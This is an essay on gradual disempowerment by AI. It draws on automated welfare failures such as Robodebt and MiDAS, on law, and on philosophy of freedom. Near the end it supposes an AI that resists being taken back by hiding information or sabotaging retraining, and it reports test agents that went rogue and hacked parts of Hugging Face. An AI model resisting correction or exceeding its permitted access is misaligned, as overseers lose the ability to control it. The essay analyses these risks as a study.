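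The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew many of the students. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Heads of department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

The agency began to mechanize this work in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. As more students applied, computers took over more steps, and automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

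This history closely matches the first steps of the proposed process. Officials kept their formal authority for years after losing most of their real authority, and no rival agency had forced the change. By the mid-1990s many students were complaining and staff found the work dull. The agency responded by reorganizing and automating more.

But the students were not necessarily worse off. The computer's decisions didn't depend on whether an official had looked out of the window and seen a student's car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research showing that decisions in comparable agencies complied with the law better when expert systems fully supported them. People still made the important choices, but discretion had passed from the officials to the system's designers, who decided how to turn vague legal terms into precise rules. When the designers misread the rules on travel expenses, a court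 rejected their interpretation.

Traffic fines changed more abruptly. A Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and if the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge considered the circumstances. From 1990, cameras photographed license plates and a computer sent out fixed fines. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow this. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notices.

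Bovens and Zouridis expected such changes mainly in large, centralized agencies whose laws take an if/then form that programmers can turn into code. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would follow. Language models can also apply rules that require an official to weigh several interests, so work that was once too loosely defined to automate may now change in the same way.

### Robodebt in Australia

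The best-documented failure of this kind is Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the royal commission that investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces her overview, which traces the scheme to a government that wanted to cut debt and appear tough on welfare fraud. Officials proposed it in early 2015. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

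For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax records with welfare claims. They picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, and a compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked their employer for details. Robodebt removed most of this work. It asked people to explain a discrepancy online, and if they didn't, it spread their income evenly over the period their employer had reported.

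Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. If her employer reported only the annual total, the system would divide it by 26 and calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to, often with a 10 percent penalty. Australian law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

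The scheme saved the department effort by giving the work to recipients, who had to find payslips up to five years old. A Senate committee, quoted by PPESydney, said this had allowed a "huge increase" in the number of investigations. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as it had previously reviewed in a year. It left its compliance division's phone number off the notices so that people would respond online. By late January 2017 the system had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

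Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The officials who prepared the proposal for Cabinet responded by leaving out any mention of averaging. Newspapers ran many stories about false debts in early 2017, but ministers defended the scheme. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected those individual cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The government's ombudsman accepted the officials' explanations and published a report that ministers cited as proof that the scheme was sound.

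Two people finally forced a change by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled debts of A$1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the overall cost to the government at about A$565 million.

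Robodebt shows that an institution may keep a cheap method it knows to be faulty as long as other people bear the loss. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and several of the people involved had good reason to know that averaging was wrong, so this was not a case of officials coming to trust a machine too much. If recipients could have taken their claims to another agency, the department would have had a reason to fix the fault sooner.

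Going back was also expensive. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer inquiries.

### False findings of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money too. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals case, the agency wanted its new software, MiDAS, to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. MiDAS went live in October 2013.

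MiDAS followed fixed rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's records did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. It issued a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 or 14 days. It did the same to people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

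The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could take it from people's tax refunds and wages. After Patti Jo Cahoo did not respond to a questionnaire in her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

A consulting company had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions. It had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. Their hesitation had been a check on the agency, and automating the findings removed it.

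MiDAS's error rate is usually given as 93 percent. That figure comes from an early review in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017). In the larger final review, officials reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of another 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70 percent overall (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

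In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. When the agency automated the decision with MiDAS, it dropped the question of intent, which required judgment. An official who phoned the claimants might have learned that many had made an honest mistake.

Michigan made the same error as Australia. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases in which staff had been involved. In 72 percent of the fraud determinations reversed by then, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

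The difference between 85 and 44 percent suggests that human involvement helped, though the agency may have sent investigators a different mix of cases. Human involvement still clearly wasn't enough. Staff who made fraud findings applied the same rules as the computer, so a person's name on a decision did not mean that anyone had considered whether the claimant was dishonest.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded" (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that there were too many. Federal officials then told the agency that a machine could not lawfully make such findings. The agency disputed this, even though it had already stopped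 making them automatically. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

Michigan gained from the errors while they lasted. According to the Wisconsin Law Review, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started, and the state laid off many staff. The agency stayed with automation after the episode, later hiring Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS.

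### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, politicians' demands for action against fraud mattered at least as much as savings. The tax authority treated small mistakes, such as sending a document late, as signs of fraud. It ordered thousands of parents to pay back benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, and DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that they had no opportunity to appeal. Spending cuts and the move to online forms had also left people with less help filling in the forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people” & failed the public* (2024).

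This case involved a statistical model that learned from past data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave each application a risk score and counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but was not told why an application had scored high, so she had nothing specific to check and could not easily dispute the score.

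A minister resigned over the scandal in 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), which found that officials had violated "fundamental principles of the rule of law," as quoted by the Associated Press. The government resigned in January 2021. Harsh laws caused much of the harm, and strict officials with paper files could have ruined many of the same families.

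None of these systems resembled the AI of 2026. Robodebt and MiDAS followed rules that a lawyer could read and show to be wrong. A language model could avoid some of their mistakes, for instance by reading a payslip or noticing that a claimant had described an honest error. But if it made other mistakes, a court might have no single rule to strike down.

### Whether budget pressure counts as rivalry

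These agencies were under pressure even without competitors. ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* explains that Australia's welfare-payment agency had to find savings every year. Because it delivered services but did not make policy, it could save only by working more efficiently or enforcing the rules more strictly. Missing a savings target may have felt to its managers much like losing business.

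The department behind Robodebt would have faced the same savings target even if no other agency had automated, so the scheme was not a response to competition. Choosing a cheaper way to meet a fixed target counts as convenience, even if the people who have to meet it feel they have no choice.

Budgets can create rivalry, though. Suppose a finance ministry sees that one agency has used AI to cut the cost of processing a claim from $50 to $30, and then gives every agency $30 a claim. An agency that still employs people to decide claims now runs short of money because another agency automated. Contracting out has a similar effect if an agency could lose its work to a company with better software.

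Elections are a less clear case because parties compete for votes, and Holmes described anti-welfare rhetoric as "easy populism." That competition helps explain why ministers wanted savings and a tough image, but they could have pursued both by hiring more investigators. They chose automation because it was cheaper.

The agency cases therefore show that institutions will delegate even without competitors, but not that officials do so for their own comfort. In the manager's rule, ministers had raised *b*, the personal value to the manager of each dollar saved. An agency whose ministers didn't care about costs might have kept its compliance officers and avoided the effort of changing.

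### Officials and judges who disagree with machines

Officials who make the decision themselves don't always follow a machine's advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments tested whether people would follow an algorithm's prediction even when other information suggested it was wrong. They found no general automation bias, unlike the study in which radiologists adopted a machine's mistakes.

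The result is only partly reassuring. The researchers compared people who received the algorithm's advice with people who received the same advice from a human expert. Both groups followed the advice about equally, so officials may still defer too much to both. The civil servants also took part soon after the childcare scandal, when they had an unusually good reason to be wary of algorithms.

Judges have been more openly independent. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back toward their old habits. Bertrand and Mullainathan would predict this "quiet life", in which secure people keep doing what they did before.

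Human overrides can make an algorithm's decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, which suggests that some judges noticed things the algorithm missed.

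Judges have high status and secure jobs, and the law expects them to use their own judgment, which could explain why they are more independent than benefits officials. A junior official with a daily quota may have to justify each disagreement with the system to a manager. Michigan's consultants proposed requiring a manager's approval whenever an examiner rejected the system's recommendation. Under such a rule, agreeing is less work than disagreeing. It may also be safer, since an official who follows the system can blame it if the decision is wrong.

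### Laws that require a human decision

Legislatures can require human judgment even when it is inconvenient. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and automation that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, a government can still automate its own decisions if its parliament agrees.

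The word "solely" also leaves room for token involvement. A Dutch official who pressed a button to accept each student grant took part in the decision, but only in form. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Michigan's later law has a similar weakness, because it bars fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

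The EU's AI Act addresses deference more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits, to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to reject the system's output, and the article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems that assess benefits.

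Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided that people are told and can contest the result or ask for a human to intervene. This protects people who object, but a claimant who doesn't understand the decision or never sees the notice may not object. When Australia tested Robodebt in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

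The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that "nothing has changed" on the framework or the audit body, and that automated programs are already producing inaccurate results. The article does not oppose automation, which it says could free officials for cases that need human judgment.

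The United States is testing AI in a much larger public program, Medicare, which provides health insurance for older Americans. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. The companies can earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to find grounds for refusal. A qualified clinician must make any decision to recommend that Medicare not pay.

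How much such a requirement protects patients or claimants depends on how much time reviewers have for each case. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day can spend at most 2.4 minutes on each. To allow 12 minutes, her agency would need five times as many reviewers and would lose much of the saving that made the system attractive.

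## Whether welcome delegation adds up to a loss of control

A country can let AI assess its benefit claims, with officials who barely read the results, and still control its benefits system. Parliament can change the law, hire more reviewers or scrap the software. To get from cases like this to the disempowerment of humanity takes an argument with several premises:

1. People and institutions delegate decisions even when no rival forces them to.
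2. They go on delegating them.
3. The delegation extends to decisions that govern collective life, such as laws, budgets and court rulings.
4. People cannot undo it once they object.

If all four premises are true, people can no longer shape, contest or revise the decisions that matter most. The history of household machines and public agencies is good evidence for one of them, that people delegate even without competition. But the conclusion also depends on the other three, and each additional premise makes it less likely. Someone who accepted that premise and gave each of the others a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the conclusion at about 34 percent.

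Delegation tends to last when it suits the person delegating. Hardly anyone went back to the washboard or the elevator operator. Michigan's unemployment agency kept using automation even after its automated system made false findings of fraud. People drop tools that stop working for them, so the AI would have to stay useful, which is a reasonable assumption.

The evidence is thinner for decisions that govern collective life. Machines have decided student grants, traffic fines and accusations of fraud, but legislatures wrote the underlying laws and courts overruled some of the results. Kulveit and colleagues, quoted by Davidson, predict that politicians will ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. But people accept AI less readily for moral decisions, and legislators have to defend their decisions in public.

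Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks AI has so far displaced people less than such predictions implied. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience that if people who expected AI to displace humans had learned five or ten years ago what it can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. This is a fair point against fast versions of the argument. It is weaker against a process that might take decades, and control over collective decisions can also pass to AI without any politician delegating one.

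### Small decisions that nobody adds up

In the 1950s, passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran in all weather. Many residents travelled by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train only in bad weather. The railway could not earn enough and ended the service in May 1959, which dismayed people who had mostly avoided it. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes.

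Travelers chose between car and train one trip at a time, and the railway made a single, permanent decision based on the total, which no one trip could change. Each choice of the car was therefore a small vote to end the train service, cast by someone who assumed it would still be there in the next snowstorm. Kahn concluded that consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. His test was to ask how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He believed the pledges would have exceeded what people were paying, but he based this on introspection.

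The railway had competitors, but its travelers were not competing with anyone, and a public office without competitors could close a service in the same way. Suppose each resident of a city asks its housing office ten questions a year. Nine are routine, and asking an AI instead of an official saves her $3 worth of time on each. The tenth is unusual, and an official's help with it is worth $50 more to her than the AI's. Every resident therefore takes the nine routine questions to the AI and the tenth to an official. The city sees that officials now handle a tenth as many questions and closes their desk. Each resident still saves $27 worth of time a year on the routine questions but loses $50 on the unusual one, which leaves her $23 worse off than when officials answered all ten.

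The city could have avoided this by asking residents whether they would pay to keep the desk. Governments often subsidize services that few people use, such as rural buses. But somebody has to notice the combined effect of residents' small choices before the desk closes, and a council that looks only at usage figures will conclude that people prefer the AI.

### The self-torturer

Kahn's travelers hurt one another by accident, but a person can also hurt herself this way. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagines someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money seems sensible every time. By the last setting she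 has $10 million and is in agony, and she would gladly give all the money back to return to zero.

Delegation could follow the same pattern. Someone who hands one more small decision to an AI each week saves a little effort and notices no change in how much control she has over her life. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, she may control very little of it.

Quinn accepted that the woman's preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first to the last. He advised her to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more turn will look better when she gets there. Critics reply that this doesn't explain which stopping point is reasonable, or why she shouldn't change her mind on reaching it.

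Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighboring settings are really the same to her. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose she first tries the settings in various orders and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7 percent of occasions and the next on 4 percent. That difference is evidence of extra pain, so at some point the extra pain from another turn will outweigh the money.

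Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of a smoker. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, every choice to smoke is identical and there is no tipping point. They propose instead that the woman with the dial has a vague project, a life free of serious pain, which no single turn destroys. This project permits her to stop at some point even if the next turn, considered alone, would leave her better off.

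Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the case is a version of the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The claim that one more turn is always worth taking is similarly convincing but false. In Elson's illustration, each turn adds 5 units of benefit, and the total pain at setting *n* is about 1.333 to the power *n*. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain, so the self-torturer should take it. The eleventh adds about 5.9, so she shouldn't. In real life there is also a first turn that isn't worth taking, though nobody can say which one it is.

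These replies suggest different precautions against delegating too much. Yearly tests without the AI could reveal losses otherwise too gradual to notice. A legislature could choose now which decisions to reserve for people, as Quinn would advise. And if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a town can justifiably refuse to hand over its next decision without proving that handing over that one would do harm. This matters because a supplier can nearly always show that the next step saves money.

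The puzzle doesn't show that delegation ends badly. Quinn stipulates that the top of the dial is agony, but a life with most decisions delegated might be pleasant. He also stipulates that the dial never turns back. If it did, the person turning it could go up until it hurt and then come back down.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

Choices that are sensible individually can also produce a bad collective result when many people consult the same AI. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a group can be right more often than its members. If 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

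Suppose all 101 voters now follow the same AI, which is right 90 percent of the time. Each voter is far more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, because all the voters make the same mistakes. Even if only 50 voters follow the AI and the other 51 think for themselves, the AI's answer wins practically every time. When it is wrong, all 51 would have to be right to outvote it.

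Real voters are less independent than Condorcet assumed, since they read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties. An AI that was right 99 percent of the time would also beat the original group. So relying on one model is sometimes an improvement, but a person can't tell from her own better results whether the group is doing better too.

Many collective questions have no right answer, and the danger in delegating them is uniformity. In the coin-flip trial, the agent without instructions made the same choices in nearly every run. If 1,000 towns asked such an agent what makes a good school, most would get the same definition, and few would try a different approach that the others could compare with their own. Competition between suppliers may help if their models really differ.

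### Who can afford to stop

Competition matters most to the claim that people can't undo what they have delegated. Suppose a country gains $100 billion a year by leaving certain decisions to AI, but its people come to value having control back at $150 billion a year. Taking the decisions back would cost $30 billion a year in training, staff and mistakes. If the country has no rivals, doing so leaves it $20 billion a year better off, so it only needs to notice the problem and act.

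If rivals that keep delegating would take $60 billion a year of the country's trade, stopping alone would leave it $40 billion a year worse off. Every country might be in the same position, in which case all would gain by stopping together, but each would lose by going first. People can fully understand this problem and still be unable to solve it.

Without competition, the argument no longer explains why the outcome would be hard to escape even for people who saw it coming. But escape may become harder over time. If going back came to cost $60 billion a year after ten more years of lost skill, stopping would leave even the country without rivals $10 billion a year worse off.

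The contrast also applies to whole societies rather than to individuals. A resident who regrets that the housing desk closed can't reopen it by refusing to use the AI. She needs a council or parliament that has the power to act for everyone and works well enough to use it.

Davidson is optimistic about reversal even with some competition. He argues that gradual disempowerment is slow, so people will understand it better once it has begun and can use AI to help them respond. He would therefore leave much of the work on it until later. The few countries and companies in the lead would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep an agreement.

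Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that stopping people from using AI would be far harder than pausing its development, mainly because nations, firms and individuals are competing. That argument mostly doesn't apply without competition, but his other point does. He argues that some time before a disaster happens, people could pass the point where no plausible way out remains, without knowing it. Waiting for clear evidence is then risky even for a society without rivals.

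### What could still keep a society from stopping

People may not notice that they have lost control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagined people relying on AI systems they couldn't understand, until society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm (The Washington Times, 2025). *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore."

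These fears are speculative. Most people already don't understand the financial system, but they notice when they lose their savings. Robodebt's victims knew something was wrong as soon as they received a false bill. A slow change in what AI systems recommend would be harder to detect because no comparable event would alert people to it.

Davidson answers that people could ask a truthful AI what was happening to them. But in the most persuasive scenario he could construct for the opposing view, many people don't want to hear the truth. They choose AI systems that play down their loss of control, and they dismiss studies showing that those systems are less reliable. His scenario involves fierce competition among about 20 leading AI companies, but people can prefer reassuring news without such competition.

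People may also notice that they are handing decisions to AI and not mind. As long as they could take the decisions back, they are not disempowered, just as someone who never votes still has the right to. But they may lose that ability while nobody wants to use it. If one generation is content to leave the courts to AI for 40 years, the next may object and find few people who have ever judged a case.

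Going back could be very disruptive for a whole society, but the disruption wouldn't have to come all at once. People could take back one court or tax office at a time, and train replacements while the AI was still doing the work. Kaczynski's claim that switching off the machines would amount to suicide assumes that people would switch them all off together. A gradual return would be hardest where automated decisions follow each other too quickly for a person to take part, as they might in running a power grid.

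The most serious obstacle to taking decisions back would be an AI that resisted. If it hid information or sabotaged the people retraining as judges, the absence of rivals would be little help. Convenience would still explain how AI came to make the decisions, but people would be unable to take them back because the AI was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend.

Developers can't yet assume that AI agents will obey them. In July 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The hack doesn't show that such agents would resist people who tried to take back a decision, but it would be unwise to assume that they would give it up.

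People may also resist taking decisions back from AI. A society without rivals would not fall behind anyone by doing so, but some of its members would still lose out. A company that charges for each automated decision would have a reason to lobby against the change, and ministers might defend a system they had introduced, as Australia's did. If such people also control the AI, they could remain in charge while the rest of the public is disempowered.

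### Whether a wanted handover is a loss

Davidson thinks the loss of control, which the argument so far has treated as something people would regret, might be an improvement. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI, one that reliably served their interests, could do better in every respect. Refusing to hand over control to it "could be a grave mistake." He compares leaving decisions to humans when such an AI is available to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. In his view, decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted, not by who makes them. People would keep their wealth and formal positions, and each could have an AI to represent their political interests.

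This argument is strong if the AI is aligned, and Davidson asks for strong evidence of that before AI replaces people. But people who have lost the skill to judge results would have to rely on AI for much of that evidence. The comparison with a child also leaves out that children grow up and take over from their parents, and that courts can remove a parent who abuses the role. Neither limit would apply to an AI that held power permanently.

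Mowshowitz believes that people will voluntarily grant AI more and more power "in a vicious cycle," even if each AI does what its user and developer want, and that humanity would probably not survive this for long. The cycle continues mainly because people who give up more control defeat those who give up less. Without that pressure, it is hard to see why people would go on surrendering land and energy until they could no longer live. But part of his reasoning doesn't depend on competition. He expects many people to make their AI systems fully autonomous because it is more efficient, and he doubts that human overseers achieve much if they know they can't decide well and are only slowing things down.

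Mowshowitz allows that people could plan for a future they don't control and still make it good, though he thinks this would be extremely hard. Davidson's case is more convincing in a world without rivals, but only while people can check that the AI still deserves the role.

Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. On this view, if people want AI to decide and are content afterwards, the handover is a gain, and preventing it would harm them. The self-torturer is a problem for this view because she prefers every step but rejects the result. Another problem is that AI can influence the preferences themselves. If an assistant has spent years persuading someone that deciding is a burden, her satisfaction is weak evidence that the change was good for her.

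A common fix is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had lived both with and without the technology. Washing machines easily pass this test. But people who grew up with AI making most decisions would have lived only with it, and people not yet born have had no say.

### Giving up freedom willingly

John Stuart Mill believed that society should let people run their own lives even when they choose badly, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery. He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that this person gives up all his later choices. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." He also thought people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money.

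Mill objects to giving up freedom permanently, so his argument doesn't apply to a woman who leaves her taxes, diary and investments to an AI she can dismiss tomorrow. Delegation also differs from a slave contract in that no single act gives everything away, so there may be no contract for a court to refuse to enforce. The comparison fits a society better than an individual, because a society that handed over its government permanently would give up the freedom of people who never agreed to it.

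In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people. Mill thought that even if the despot governed well, his subjects' minds and morals would weaken from lack of use. Research on deskilling only partly supports this prediction. People might put the time they saved into friendship, science or local clubs, and develop their abilities there.

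The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to such a ruler even if nobody's abilities decline. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her choices at will. A slave whose kindly master lets her do as she pleases all her life is still unfree, because she depends on his goodwill, which he could withdraw. On this view, a society that could not overrule its AI would be unfree however well the AI treated it.

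Pettit accepts some delegation. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he describes someone who gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. He isn't dominating her when he refuses her a drink that evening, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement. An AI that made most of a country's decisions could be like the friend if voters could take back that power. Otherwise it could be like the master.

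Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference, reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, they would say, his slave loses little freedom by being subject to his power. For AI, the strength of this objection depends on the evidence that the system will stay benevolent. Pettit's account has another limit, since he thinks only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate. It would apply to a supplier that could change its model whenever it liked, but less clearly to a society gradually changed by thousands of automated decisions that nobody controlled.

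### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

Whether to willingly hand control to AI became a public dispute in late 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning, which is close to Davidson's, is that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, just as people should drive less once cars drive themselves more safely.

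Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Economists have measured this wish to decide in the laboratory. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to Castro.

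Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), Amodei too called letting AI govern "a terrible idea." He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He accepted that society might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses so that people could adjust to losing jobs. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

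Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products," as quoted in a second article by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint about Amodei himself. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI, because nobody voted for it. All these executives sell systems that do more and more of people's work, so their statements are poor evidence of what their companies will do.

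A week before the quarrel, Ball had named the belief in a handover in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay for OpenAI that was adapted from his Harvard lecture and expressed his own views. The title refers to this belief, which he finds common in the industry. He told his audience that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball rejects the belief but concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones. His main fear is therefore competition rather than convenience.

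Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car, whose passenger still chooses where to go, but less clear for public administration. Assessing a student's grant application is a task, but the designers of the Dutch system ended up interpreting the law as well. A government could hand over hundreds of such tasks, each for a good reason, without ever voting to let AI govern. Whether AI was governing anyway would depend on whether an elected body could still take the tasks back.
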